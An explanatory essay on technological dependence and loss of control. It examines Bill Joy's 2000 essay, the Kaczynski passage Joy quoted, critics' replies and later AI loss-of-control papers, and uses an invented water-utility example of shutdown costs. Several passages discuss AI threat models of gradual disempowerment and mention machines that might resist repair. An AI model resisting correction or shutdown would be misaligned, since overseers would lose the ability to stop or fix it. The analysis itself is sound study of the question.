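# Technological complexity, dependence on machines and the loss of human control

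## What did Bill Joy's essay say about depending on machines?

People in industrial societies rely on machines that few of them could repair and no single person fully understands. Some writers have argued that as machines grow more complicated and make more of the decisions, people will lose the ability to correct them or do without them. The English writer Samuel Butler warned in a newspaper letter of 1863 that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day, and that if they could no longer bring themselves to destroy the machines, their servitude had already begun. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells where one Machine supplies their air, food and company. They die when it breaks down because nobody understands it well enough to repair it.

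The best-known recent version of this warning is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which the American computer scientist Bill Joy published in the technology magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had spent his career building computers, so his warning carried more weight in the industry than the same warning from a novelist. According to *Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000), he led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, left the university in 1982 to co-found the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and later co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology.

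Readers often treat two arguments in Joy's essay as one. Most of the essay is about robots, organisms and tiny machines that might copy themselves. A much shorter part is about dependence on machines, and Joy took it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber.

### Complexity, dependence and control

The argument about dependence brings together several ideas that are easy to confuse, and a city's water supply helps to keep them apart.

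A system's complexity is the number of its parts and the number of ways they affect one another, including ways its designers did not plan. A water supply has reservoirs, pumps, treatment works, valves and pipes, and needs electricity, chlorine deliveries and control software. Some links between these parts become apparent only when something fails. When a power cut stops the pumps, pressure in the mains falls and dirty groundwater seeps in through old cracks, so the water may still be unsafe to drink after the power returns.

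People depend on a system when they would suffer serious harm if it stopped. Nearly everyone in the city depends on its water system in this way, whether or not they think about it.

Control over a system is the ability to notice what it is doing, change it, and stop or replace it without intolerable expense or disruption. A water utility's engineers measure pressure and chlorine, adjust the dose, and shut off a burst main while tankers supply the street. A single resident can do none of this. An institution usually holds control, and residents share in it only indirectly, through a regulator or an election.

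People have lost control of a system when no person or institution can correct, stop or replace it without unacceptable consequences. The city would lose control of its water supply if the treatment works began adding the wrong doses of chemicals to the water, the staff could neither find the cause nor override the equipment, and the city had no other source of water.

An ordinary city depends almost completely on its water supply and still controls it. According to the passage that Joy reprinted, people who depend this heavily on certain kinds of machines will eventually lose control of them.

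### The main argument: things that copy themselves

Joy worried most about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. He feared that their products could copy themselves, a danger that has little to do with dependence on machines. A factory has to build every bomb and someone has to set it off, whereas a flu virus uses its host's body to make more of itself. Joy told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year, that engineers might produce something that spreads like the virus, "a creation that is suddenly impossible to get rid of". In the essay he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase Dixon quotes, because an individual or small group would need only the know-how, not a large plant or rare material. The most extreme case was what nanotechnologists called gray goo, a mass of microscopic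 replicators that spreads until it has destroyed the living world.

Joy expected computing power to keep growing at its usual rate for another thirty years, so that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", devices that would build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years. More than twenty years later, no such assemblers exist. As a remedy, he proposed relinquishment, an agreement to give up research in the most dangerous areas, and suggested inspections modeled on those for biological weapons.

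In the argument about self-replication, people lose control because the technology spreads beyond anyone's reach, as a plague does. In the argument about dependence, people can still turn the machines off but dare not, because they rely on them too heavily. The two problems need different remedies, so even a watertight ban on self-replicating machines would not make a country less dependent on its power grid or its banks' computers.

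Some early readers thought the shorter argument was getting too much attention. In The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (March 2000), the reporter complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had "pounced on" the extract about human control of machines, although Joy's thesis was about something else. The essay does give more space to other subjects. But the extract's argument doesn't depend on assemblers or gray goo, so errors in Joy's forecasts about them would not refute it.

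### The passage about dependence

Joy found the extract in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of systems that recognise print and speech. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology and looked forward to it, but he also quoted several paragraphs of a much darker forecast. Joy already found the forecast troubling when he turned the page and learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber.

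Kaczynski murdered three people and injured 24 more with bombs he posted or delivered over seventeen years, beginning in 1978, according to *The Unabomber* (2008), the FBI's short history of the case. In 1995 he sent out a 35,000-word essay on the ills of modern society. The FBI's director and the attorney general approved its publication in the hope that a reader would recognise the writer, and Kaczynski's brother David did. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, and he pleaded guilty in January 1998.

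Joy condemned Kaczynski as murderous and criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. But Joy wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument, and he admitted, with evident discomfort, that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this single passage.

The passage takes up three numbered paragraphs of the manifesto as The Washington Post (1995) printed it. Kaczynski began by assuming that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, so machines do all the work. People would then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control over them, he wrote.

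For the case where the machines decide, he thought people might drift into dependence on them, rather than hand over power on purpose or have it seized. As society and its problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent, people leave more decisions to the machines because the machines' decisions turn out better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running are too complex for any human being to make intelligently, and by then "the machines will be in effective control". People cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

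Each step in this drift is voluntary and, on its own, sensible. A hospital that lets a program choose drug doses because the program makes fewer mistakes is doing right by its patients. The drift can happen without machines wanting power or people being careless, which is probably why Joy found the passage hard to dismiss. But the passage assumes that people lose the ability to make the decisions themselves and the ability to turn the machines off together. Whether one loss leads to the other needs testing.

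Kaczynski thought that if people kept control of the machines, an ordinary man might control his own car or computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. He said this was already true in 1995, but he expected better techniques to give the elite more control over everyone else. He also expected human work to become unnecessary, which would make most people a useless burden. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted one might look after them, find them wholesome hobbies and give "treatment" to the discontented, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

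The second outcome is grim, but somebody can still correct or stop the machines, so it is not loss of control in the sense defined above. Most people lose their share of that control because nobody needs their labour, which leaves them little to bargain with. The two outcomes also rest on different assumptions about complexity. If the decisions become too difficult for any human being, the elite cannot make them either, and will come to depend on the machines like everyone else. The elite can stay in charge only if at least a few people still understand the machines. Kaczynski did not say which outcome he thought more likely.

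### What Kaczynski wanted, and what Joy wanted

Kaczynski used the passage to argue for destroying industrial society as a whole, which Joy never demanded. He rejected partial measures because he saw modern technology as a single, tightly organised system, so that anyone who wants to keep some of it has to keep most of it.

Later in the manifesto he explained why, distinguishing technology that a small community can maintain without outside help from technology that depends on large-scale organisation. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels and smiths could still make steel, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and nobody rebuilt them. He argued that most technology developed since the Industrial Revolution depends on large-scale organisation, as the aqueducts did. A handful of local craftsmen could hardly make a refrigerator without factory-made parts,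 and even if they did, they would still need the right gas and a generator, which itself requires a lot of copper wire. He thought that if such knowledge were lost for a generation or so, people would need centuries to recover it.

That argument about dependence involves no intelligent machines, and it is in some ways more persuasive than the famous passage because anyone can check the refrigerator example. It also exposes a tension in Kaczynski's position. In the passage on drift, people have "no practical choice" but to accept what the machines decide. Yet he believed that people could shut down the whole industrial system, and he urged them to do it, while conceding that the world's population "necessarily will decrease" as a result. He can only have meant that almost everyone would refuse to accept the consequences of the alternative. The definition of control therefore has to require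 that the consequences of stopping a machine be bearable, since nearly any machine can be stopped by someone willing to accept enough deaths.

Joy wanted scientists and governments to agree on which lines of research to give up, and to start discussing this before the technologies were in use. He considered the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have met to discuss arms control since 1957, a good model that had started roughly fifteen years too late for the atomic bomb.

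### Joy's own addition: changes that cascade

Joy added his own explanation of why inventions so often have unintended effects. He argued that the systems in question consist of many parts that interact and feed back on one another, so a change cascades in ways that are difficult to predict, especially where human behaviour is involved. He gave the examples of antibiotics, whose overuse had bred resistant bacteria, and DDT, which was sprayed to eliminate malaria and had bred resistant mosquitoes.

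Joy's point about cascades fills a gap in Kaczynski's account. In the drift that Kaczynski described, the machines' decisions keep giving good results, and the only trouble is that people no longer make those decisions, which some readers might not mind. If Joy is right, a system's complexity may cause it to do something nobody wanted, after people have come to depend on it too much to switch it off.

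Still, a change that is hard to predict may be easy to correct. A doctor who cannot foresee which infection will become resistant can test for resistance and prescribe another drug, as long as one is available. Joy's point about cascades shows that people who run complex systems should expect surprises, but he offered no evidence on whether they would notice them in time.

Joy told Walker he thought a disaster might start from "a couple of benign things that come together in an unexpected way", and that he feared a normal business venture with an unforeseen outcome more than a megalomaniac out of a James Bond film. He put the small number of nuclear accidents down partly to luck and partly to very careful management. He thus credited people with running some of the most complex and dangerous machines fairly well, but he doubted that anyone could manage so carefully once almost everybody had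 the technology. He also said that technology was now evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, and that the institutions through which societies make collective decisions were not keeping pace. He gave no measurement to support the figure, so it is best read as rhetoric.

### The first replies

Newspapers picked up the story before most people had seen the magazine. They focused on Joy's statement that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", as in The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000). In *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Piller reported the historian Theodore Roszak's view that terrorists and governments were a lesser danger than corporations. Roszak expected new technologies to get out of control through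 corporations, because competition always defeats the cautious few. Competition also offers a reason why people would not simply halt halfway through the drift Kaczynski described. A firm whose staff still make decisions that a machine makes better will lose customers to a firm that lets the machine decide.

*Wired* printed about ten pages of letters from 85 readers in its July 2000 issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), an online post, describes most of the letters as favourable, with many correspondents sharing Joy's forebodings. This disappointed the post's writer, who had expected the magazine's optimistic readers to attack him. Because editors choose which letters to print, the selection is weak evidence of what readers in general thought. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, and separately Kurzweil, wrote longer replies about whether societies can steer their technology.

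Two of the letters described the danger as something that had already arrived. George Dyson, a historian of technology who had borrowed the title of his book *Darwin Among the Machines* from Butler's letter of 1863, wrote that people were becoming parts of a machine and that much of what Kaczynski feared had already happened. Amy Larkin wrote that society had already surrendered to the automobile. Her example shows that people can come to depend on machines without Kaczynski's opening assumption that the machines are superior. Cars of that period made no decisions, but if a town puts its shops and jobs beyond walking distance, its residents need cars anyway. The example also makes the argument less frightening. Governments could not have abolished the car, but they imposed speed limits, seat belts and exhaust standards on it, so society kept a good deal of control despite its dependence.

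Two other correspondents thought Joy had misdescribed the situation. One of them, Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, replied that of course technology has brakes. That is a reasonable answer to Joy's slogan, but it barely addresses the argument about dependence, because Kaczynski had granted that the machines could be turned off and doubted only that anyone would accept the consequences.

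Michael Lyons wrote that computers stop evolving without people. This was plainly true in 2000, and it counts against the assumption that no human effort will be necessary. But people can depend on machines that also depend on them. For example, the staff of a power station can shut it down by leaving work, but their own homes would lose power along with everyone else's.

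## Is depending on a machine the same as losing control of it?

Kaczynski's forecast takes only a few sentences, and a reader who agrees with the beginning can reach the end without noticing how much he added on the way. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The problems that a society faces become more complex.
2. Machines come to decide these problems better than people do.
3. Each decision to hand a task to a machine is therefore reasonable.
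4. People become unable to make the decisions themselves.
5. Stopping the machines becomes too costly.
6. The machines are therefore in effective control.

Steps 3 and 6 are inferences, and they can fail even if all the earlier steps are true. The other four are forecasts, which evidence could support or undermine.

Writers on artificial intelligence still use the argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes people losing control through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions. Each one saves time or money, but eventually people would lose too much by turning the AI off.

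### How far each step follows

Society's problems are plausibly becoming more complex, but Kaczynski did not measure this. Someone could measure it for one service, such as a city's bread supply, by counting the firms, materials and computer systems it depends on now and in earlier decades. The trend would probably not be the same everywhere. Health services, for instance, no longer have to organise routine smallpox vaccination, because the disease has been eradicated. Machines may also create some of the complexity that people need machines to deal with. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need more AI to keep up.

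Greater complexity does not guarantee that machines will make better decisions than people, because a problem can become too hard for both. A fair comparison would give both the same cases, including rare ones, since a program that does better on an ordinary day may do much worse in an emergency its designers never considered. Somebody also has to define "better". A program that chooses drug doses could aim for the fewest deaths, the least pain or the lowest bill, and being good at arithmetic does not qualify a machine to choose among these goals.

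If machines do decide better, handing a task to them is reasonable for whoever does so, provided they weigh the later drawbacks as well as the immediate savings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes delegations that each seem rational in isolation, although each makes it slightly harder to act without the machine. Suppose that ten hospitals in a region adopt the same dosing program, one after another, and stop employing pharmacists who can work out doses by hand. The first hospital takes little risk, because it can borrow pharmacists from the other nine if the program fails. Once the tenth hospital switches, there are none left to borrow. The first hospital is now in more danger, though it has made no new decision. Testing this argument would require evidence on whether organisations consider how hard a system will be to leave when they buy it, and whether anyone takes into account the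 added risk to their neighbours.

Reasonable delegation need not leave people unable to do the work. A hospital can use the program every day and still train its pharmacists. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) separates rational delegation from a harmful kind, in which a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and denies or plays down the loss. A driver who follows satellite navigation but could still find the way with a map meets only the first of these conditions, which the paper treats as efficiency. This theory is about individuals. Kaczynski's argument requires a more widespread loss of ability, because he supposed that no human being could make the decisions intelligently. To test his claim, researchers would have to measure how well the best available people do the work without the machine.

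Being unable to make the decisions is also different from being unable to stop the machines. No human can match the best chess programs, but hardly anyone would suffer if they all stopped tomorrow. A city cannot do without its water pumps for a week, even if the water company's engineers understand them perfectly. Skill is one of several things that affect how much harm a shutdown does, because trained staff can sometimes take over from a machine.

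The size of a system can also affect how much harm its breakdown does. In his manifesto *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski (1995) claimed that the bigger the industrial system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, and concluded that it had better break down soon. But size can also help, as when a large electricity grid draws on power stations in other regions after one station fails. Records of how much damage past stoppages did, and how quickly service returned, would show which effect is greater in a particular industry.

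### Costly to stop, but still under control

Even if the first five steps are all true, it does not follow that people have lost control, because control includes the ability to change a machine while it is running.

A city cannot do without its water supply, but people still control it. The utility can replace its pumps one at a time, and the public authority above it can order changes or dismiss the managers. A patient under anaesthetic is even more dependent, since stopping the operation halfway might kill him and he can do nothing himself. But he has given up control only for a few hours, and to other people. The surgeon can change the plan, a colleague can take over, and the hospital can act if the surgeon is incompetent.

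The same goes for electricity grids. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a future AI infrastructure to them because nobody can shut them off without immense harm. The comparison is fair as a description of dependence, but engineers can control a grid without shutting all of it down. They disconnect a damaged line, or tell one power station to produce less and another to produce more.

People can also lose control of something they never depended on. In 1935 scientists released cane toads in Queensland, Australia, to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads spread across the north of the country and poisoned native animals that ate them. No farm or town would suffer if the toads all died, but nobody knows how to get rid of them. Joy's self-replicating machines would be a similar case.

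Even when stopping machines would do too much harm, people lose control of them only if they can neither correct them while they run nor replace them a piece at a time. Kaczynski may have thought he had shown that people would lose both abilities when he wrote that the decisions needed to keep the system running would become too complex for human beings. If operators don't understand a system, their attempts to correct it may make it worse. But someone who could not have made a decision may still recognise a bad result and restore yesterday's settings. A nurse who could not have calculated a dose can see that the patient has stopped breathing, and can stop the drip. People would have to lose these simpler abilities too before the machines were out of their control.

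Legal power over a machine does not prove that people still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because the organisation has no workable alternative. According to the paper, control depends on whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. A regulator that can legally close a city's only waterworks has less control than the statute suggests, unless it can also order repairs and has staff who can tell whether the company made them.

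### Can a machine with no aims be "in control"?

Even when nobody can correct or stop a machine, it is odd to say the machine is in control. When a lorry's brakes fail on a hill, the driver loses control of it, but that doesn't mean the lorry is in control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes whoever sets the goals from the system used to achieve them. By this definition, a thermostat does not control the temperature of a house, because the householder chooses it, although engineers call such devices controllers. A machine with no aims cannot set goals, so it cannot be in control. It can still cause people to lose control, and Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

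Kaczynski's conclusion is therefore easier to defend if it means that nobody is in control, rather than that machines are. He himself said that he did not expect machines to seize power wilfully. The weaker claim would still be alarming if true, but it would call for different remedies. A machine without aims has no reason to resist repair, so the obstacles to repairing it are expense and ignorance, which people can reduce. Machines with aims of their own might resist, and people could lose control of them for that separate reason.

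Whether control has been lost depends on which group one asks about. Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If only the supplier can alter the software that runs a city's waterworks, the city council may feel that the machine is in charge when the supplier is. That is closer to Kaczynski's other outcome, in which an elite controls the large systems. The council has lost its share of control, but it can still bargain with the supplier or take it to court.

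By this definition, depending on a machine can also give people more control over their lives, a consequence Kaczynski would have disliked. People with piped water depend on more machinery than people who carry water from a river, but they achieve the goal of having clean water far more reliably. They may still have little control over the machinery, which is the kind of control the numbered argument is about. People can gain one kind of control while losing the other for a long time, so they may not notice the loss.

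### A rule for stopping a faulty machine

How much control people have over a machine depends partly on what it would cost to do without it. The cost of stopping a system is the total harm that follows from switching it off, until it or a substitute is running. A fallback is another way of doing the work in the meantime, such as opening and closing valves by hand. A simple rule connects them: stop a faulty system only if the harm of leaving it running exceeds the cost of stopping it. In symbols, stop if

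H > c × d

where H is the harm that stopping would prevent, c is the cost of each day without the system, and d is the number of days until it or a substitute is running.

All figures in this example are invented. A program controls a region's water supply, and a fault in it will do $50 million of damage unless someone switches it off. The utility has crews who can operate the valves by hand while engineers repair the program, which takes one day. With this fallback, a day without the program costs $2 million, so switching it off costs far less than the damage it prevents.

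Ten years later the same fault appears in the same program. By now the utility has disbanded the crews and removed the manual controls, and no engineer remembers how to restart the system from scratch. Stopping the program would cost $800 million, because it would take 20 days to get the water running again and each day would cost $40 million. Under the rule, the utility should leave the program running and accept $50 million of damage.

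The machine has not changed, but people have less control over it. Stopping the program used to cost $2 million, so it was worth doing for any fault that would cause more damage than that. Stopping it now costs $800 million, so the utility has to tolerate any fault that would cause less damage than that, unless it can repair the program while it runs. The cost is 400 times higher because each day of stoppage costs 20 times as much and the stoppage lasts 20 times as long.

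If stopping costs little, people can also act on a suspicion. Suppose an alarm goes off and the engineers think there is only a one in ten chance that the fault is real. The expected damage is a tenth of $50 million, or $5 million. With the fallback, it is still worth stopping the program to check. Without it, the engineers would wait, and might not learn that the fault was real until it had caused damage.

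A sensible utility might let this happen if its manager counts the frequent small losses but ignores a rare large one. Suppose the crews cost $3 million a year and the fault appears once in twenty years. Over that time, the utility spends $60 million on crews to save $48 million, so disbanding them looks reasonable. But the program could also break down by itself, leaving nobody the choice of whether to stop it. Such a breakdown costs $2 million with crews and $800 million without them. Even if the chance of one is only one in a hundred each year, the crews save almost $8 million a year on average, well over twice what they cost. Step 3 of Kaczynski's argument fails here, because disbanding the crews looks reasonable only if the manager leaves out this risk.

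The rule describes what would be best for everyone affected, but the people who can stop the program may have other concerns. If customers bear nearly all of the $50 million and the utility has to pay for the stoppage, its managers may keep the program running even when stopping would cost only $2 million. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, describes controllers who know they ought to take a system offline but are unwilling to. They may fear losing revenue or disrupting an essential service. Powerful investors may oppose a shutdown, or the controllers may have staked their reputations on the project and find it hard to admit it has gone wrong. A fallback does little about the last two problems, which require someone outside the project with the authority to order a shutdown.

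### Getting control back

The cost of stopping can also fall. Suppose the utility divides the region into 20 equal districts, so that engineers can isolate the one with the fault. Switching off one district costs $2 million a day, a twentieth of the $40 million a day for the whole region. Over 20 days this comes to $40 million, which is less than the damage the fault would do, so stopping is again the cheaper choice, even though nobody has brought back the crews.

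Redundancy means having a second system that can carry some or all of the load. A backup that supplied nine tenths of the water would reduce the daily cost of the stoppage to $4 million, but over 20 days that would still come to $80 million, more than the damage from the fault. The utility would also have to learn to restart the main system faster. If the restart took ten days, the cost would drop to $40 million.

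| Arrangement (invented figures) | Cost per day | Days | Cost of stopping | Stop for a $50 million fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews can work the valves by hand | $2 million | 1 | $2 million | Yes |
| No fallback | $40 million | 20 | $800 million | No |
| Shut down one district out of 20 | $2 million | 20 | $40 million | Yes |
| Backup carries nine tenths of the load | $4 million | 20 | $80 million | No |
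| Same backup, faster restart | $4 million | 10 | $40 million | Yes |

These benefits depend on conditions that are easy to get wrong. Closing one district helps only if the fault is confined to it, and a backup helps only if it does not have the same fault. A second copy of the same program would probably fail in the same way at the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists ways to make an interruption less harmful, including independent fallbacks, people who have kept their expertise, and tested procedures for changing over. The procedures need testing because if a utility has never run on its backup, its estimate of ten days for the restart is only a guess.

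Gradual replacement avoids a complete stoppage. The utility builds a new system alongside the old one and moves the districts over one by one. This is too slow for a fault that does all its damage this week, but it suits one that does harm year after year. Suppose the old program wastes $50 million worth of water a year. Leaving it in place for ten years costs $500 million, and switching it off abruptly costs $800 million. If a replacement takes three years and costs $150 million, and the waste continues in full until the work is finished, the waste adds another $150 million. The total is $300 million, which makes gradual replacement the cheapest of the three. Kaczynski considered only whether people could "just turn the machines off", and his picture of dependence is least realistic here, because hardly anyone gets rid of an essential system that way if they can avoid it.

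### Replies from Bringsjord, Kilty and Moen

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, replied that Joy's case for pessimism about AI and robotics fails. He called the argument in the Kaczynski passage fallacious. Among other things, he objected that Joy had assumed a person is ultimately software that could move from one body to another. This objection is a serious problem for predictions that people will download themselves into robots, but the worry about dependence doesn't require that assumption.

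Bringsjord also remarked that after half a century of effort, no computer could hold a conversation like a sharp toddler, though he said his case against Joy did not rest on this. This was a fair reason to doubt Kaczynski's opening assumption at the time, but computers can now converse fluently. Bringsjord conceded that the future may turn out dark, but argued that Joy's reasoning did not show that it would. He thought humanity had more to fear from what some people might do with robots than from the robots themselves.

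Bringsjord gave his constructive answer in a separate paper with Arkoudas and Bello, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). It proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. Engineers would translate the code into a formal logic of what is permitted, required and forbidden, and add a description of the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital floor plan. The robot would need a proof before every meaningful action, with an explanation in ordinary English for the people overseeing it, who would step in when the logic could not settle a case. Bringsjord and his co-authors saw no reason why engineers could not rule out a takeover by malicious robots, although they allowed that methods not based on logic might also succeed.

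This proposal is relevant to step 4 because people can often check a proof they could never have found. But a proof is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong or incomplete. If the floor plan is out of date, or the code doesn't cover a certain kind of patient, the robot may prove that a harmful action is permissible. The proposal also doesn't make stopping any less harmful, since a hospital that relied entirely on well-behaved robots would be in just as much trouble if they stopped working.

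Other critics thought that dependence was nothing new. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, a premise-by-premise reply, wrote that it was too late to worry about drifting into dependence, since the Earth could not support its present population without technology. He added that people had relied on crops and animals for thousands of years without worrying about it. He expected electorates to keep some hold on any technical elite, because politicians get their power from voters. His reply gives a good reason not to treat dependence as a disaster in itself. But Kilty also wrote that humanity had "already run up this box canyon" (a canyon with only one way in or out), so he agreed with Kaczynski that people could not easily turn back. His argument about voters applies only to decisions that politicians can still influence.

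In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argued that Kaczynski considered harms serious when technology caused them but bearable when nature did. Kaczynski thought that people without modern technology could accept the risk of disease stoically, but did not expect the same of people in industrial societies. He worried that lives now depend on power plants that might fail, but overlooked that they once depended on rain that might not come. He also gave little weight to the benefits of technology, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century.

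Moen could have made more of his comparison with rain. A farmer waiting for rain depended on something that nobody could correct, stop or replace. With an irrigation pump he is still dependent, but a mechanic can repair the pump. In much of industrial history, people similarly exchanged a dependence they could not control for one they could partly control. However, Moen's criticism does not refute the numbered argument, because someone can value modern medicine as highly as he does and still fear that people will lose the ability to correct the machines that provide it.

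Moen took part of that fear seriously. He accepted Kaczynski's claim that people can control only what they can predict, and concluded that technological progress has always been out of control in this sense, since nobody could have known that the printing press would trigger the Reformation. He also conceded that people might be unable to control technology even if they could predict its effects, because a group that holds back falls behind groups that don't. In terms of the stopping rule, this competition makes stopping more harmful to whoever stops first.

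People can probably control a machine without predicting everything it will do. A helmsman can hold a course without predicting the next gust of wind, by watching the compass and correcting each error as it appears. People control many machines in the same way. This works as long as errors show up early, someone recognises them, and there is time to correct them before the damage becomes permanent.

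## Can people control systems that nobody fully understands?

A helmsman can correct his course without predicting the wind because he knows how his ship should behave. In many large systems, nobody knows how the whole system should behave. An engineer at a bank may understand the program that moves money between accounts, but not the network that carries its messages or the chips it runs on. Without someone who understands how the whole system should behave, people may not recognise an error until it is too late to correct it.

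### Winner on the loss of agency

The American political theorist Langdon Winner set out this worry in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), more than twenty years before Joy. He began with a belief he found in Plato and Thomas Hobbes, that people best understand the things they make. Winner thought modern technology had made this false. Human knowledge keeps growing, but one person can learn only so much, so each person is ignorant of a larger share of it. The writer Arthur Koestler had called the modern city-dweller an "urban barbarian" who uses taps and switches without taking an interest in how they work. Winner accepted the description but did not blame city-dwellers, because even the most curious person could learn only a small part of what keeps a city going.

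Winner used the term manifest complexity for the many specialised activities in a modern society and the connections between them, which are in plain view although nobody can follow them all. Electronics adds concealed complexity. People once handled banking and travel reservations, two of Winner's examples, face to face or on paper. When computers took over the work, the connections moved inside the machine, out of public view. A clerk copying figures by hand might notice an odd one, but a computer won't flag it unless someone builds a check into the program.

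Winner argued that this ignorance leads to a loss of agency. People can no longer steer technical systems towards goals they have consciously chosen, and they struggle to say who is responsible for what the systems do. His most vivid example is from 1 August 1914, when Germany ordered a general mobilisation. The plan covered two million men and specified how many train axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral and ordered his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west, but Moltke replied that it could not be done.

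Winner took the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, and he acknowledged her evidence that the army could have halted the plan. If so, someone could still have controlled the trains, but the Kaiser did not know enough to overrule his general. A ruler who doesn't understand a system has to take the specialists' word for what is possible, and they may be mistaken or unwilling.

Winner's evidence about responsibility is harder to answer. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, people both close to the killing and far from it had excuses. Lieutenant William Calley's defence argued that he was a mere cipher in a vast army, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. In the late 1960s, a presidential panel on the Department of Defense often could not find out where important decisions had been made, which makes it hard for an organisation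 to avoid repeating bad ones.

Winner considered the objection that people don't need to understand a garbage disposal unit to switch it on, and that such ignorance leaves them free for other things. He answered that people who merely use technology have no say in its design or operation. That is true of most users, but a water company can control its pumps well even when the city's residents know nothing about them.

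The political scientist Charles Lindblom had a better reply, which was that officials don't need an overview if they change policies in small steps and each important interest has some agency looking after it. Winner compared this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and pointed to modern cities, where many separate improvements had added up to confusion. He asked whether Lindblom's method would still work if change became too rapid or society too complex. Lindblom himself had made slow change a condition. This is sensible because people can usually reverse a small step, and can learn from its results before taking another.

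Winner's specialists each understand their own part of a system, so enough of them together might be able to explain the whole. Later writers doubted this. Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, argued in *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement* (2016) that technologies have become too entangled with one another for any expert to grasp the whole. In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman traced this to engineers adding new features on top of old ones, connecting systems that used to be separate, and writing special rules for rare cases. After thirty years a program may contain rules whose purpose nobody remembers, so calling in more specialists will not help. Arbesman still recommended studying such systems as a naturalist studies wildlife, by collecting examples of odd behaviour and tinkering with small parts to see what happens.

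### Dividing a system into modules

Specialists are least likely to know how their parts of a system affect one another, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), any of which might interact in a way that matters, and no team could examine them all by hand.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) gave a reason to think that people seldom need to understand a system fully to control it. He observed that most complex systems consist of subsystems, which in turn consist of smaller ones. He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts of each subsystem affect each other strongly but affect other subsystems only weakly.

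His example was a building with perfect insulation in its outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room will reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but the rooms will take days to match each other. In the first few hours, the rooms have little effect on one another. After that, an observer can ignore the cubicles and follow the whole building with one thermometer per room.

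Engineers can design a system this way. Suppose they divide the 1,000 parts into 20 modules of 50, and allow parts in different modules to affect each other only through a single connection between the two modules. Each module has 1,225 internal pairs, which makes 24,500 for all 20, and there are 190 pairs of modules. The total is 24,690, about a twentieth of the original number. The team in charge of one module needs to know only its 1,225 internal pairs and its 19 connections to other modules.

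Modules also make a system easier to build and repair. Simon told a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins ten of these into a larger unit, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part, Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. (The true figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, when nine in ten attempts reach the full ten.) Similarly, an engineer can replace one faulty module without dismantling the rest, which makes gradual replacement possible.

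Not every system has this structure. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, calls Simon's account of social complexity significantly incomplete because he never took up the later theory of complex adaptive systems. In another blog post, Konrad Hinsen says that the architecture Simon described is uncommon in software and that today's programming tools do not seem to support it. If Hinsen is right, the calculation above is a better description of what software engineers could achieve than of what they usually do.

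### When modules share a part

The calculation also assumes that modules connect only where their designers intended. Suppose all 20 modules use the same software library, a ready-made piece of code that programmers borrow instead of writing their own. Counted as one more part, the library adds only 20 connections, raising the total from 24,690 to 24,710, but a fault in it can now affect every module at once. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term interactive complexity for unplanned connections like these.

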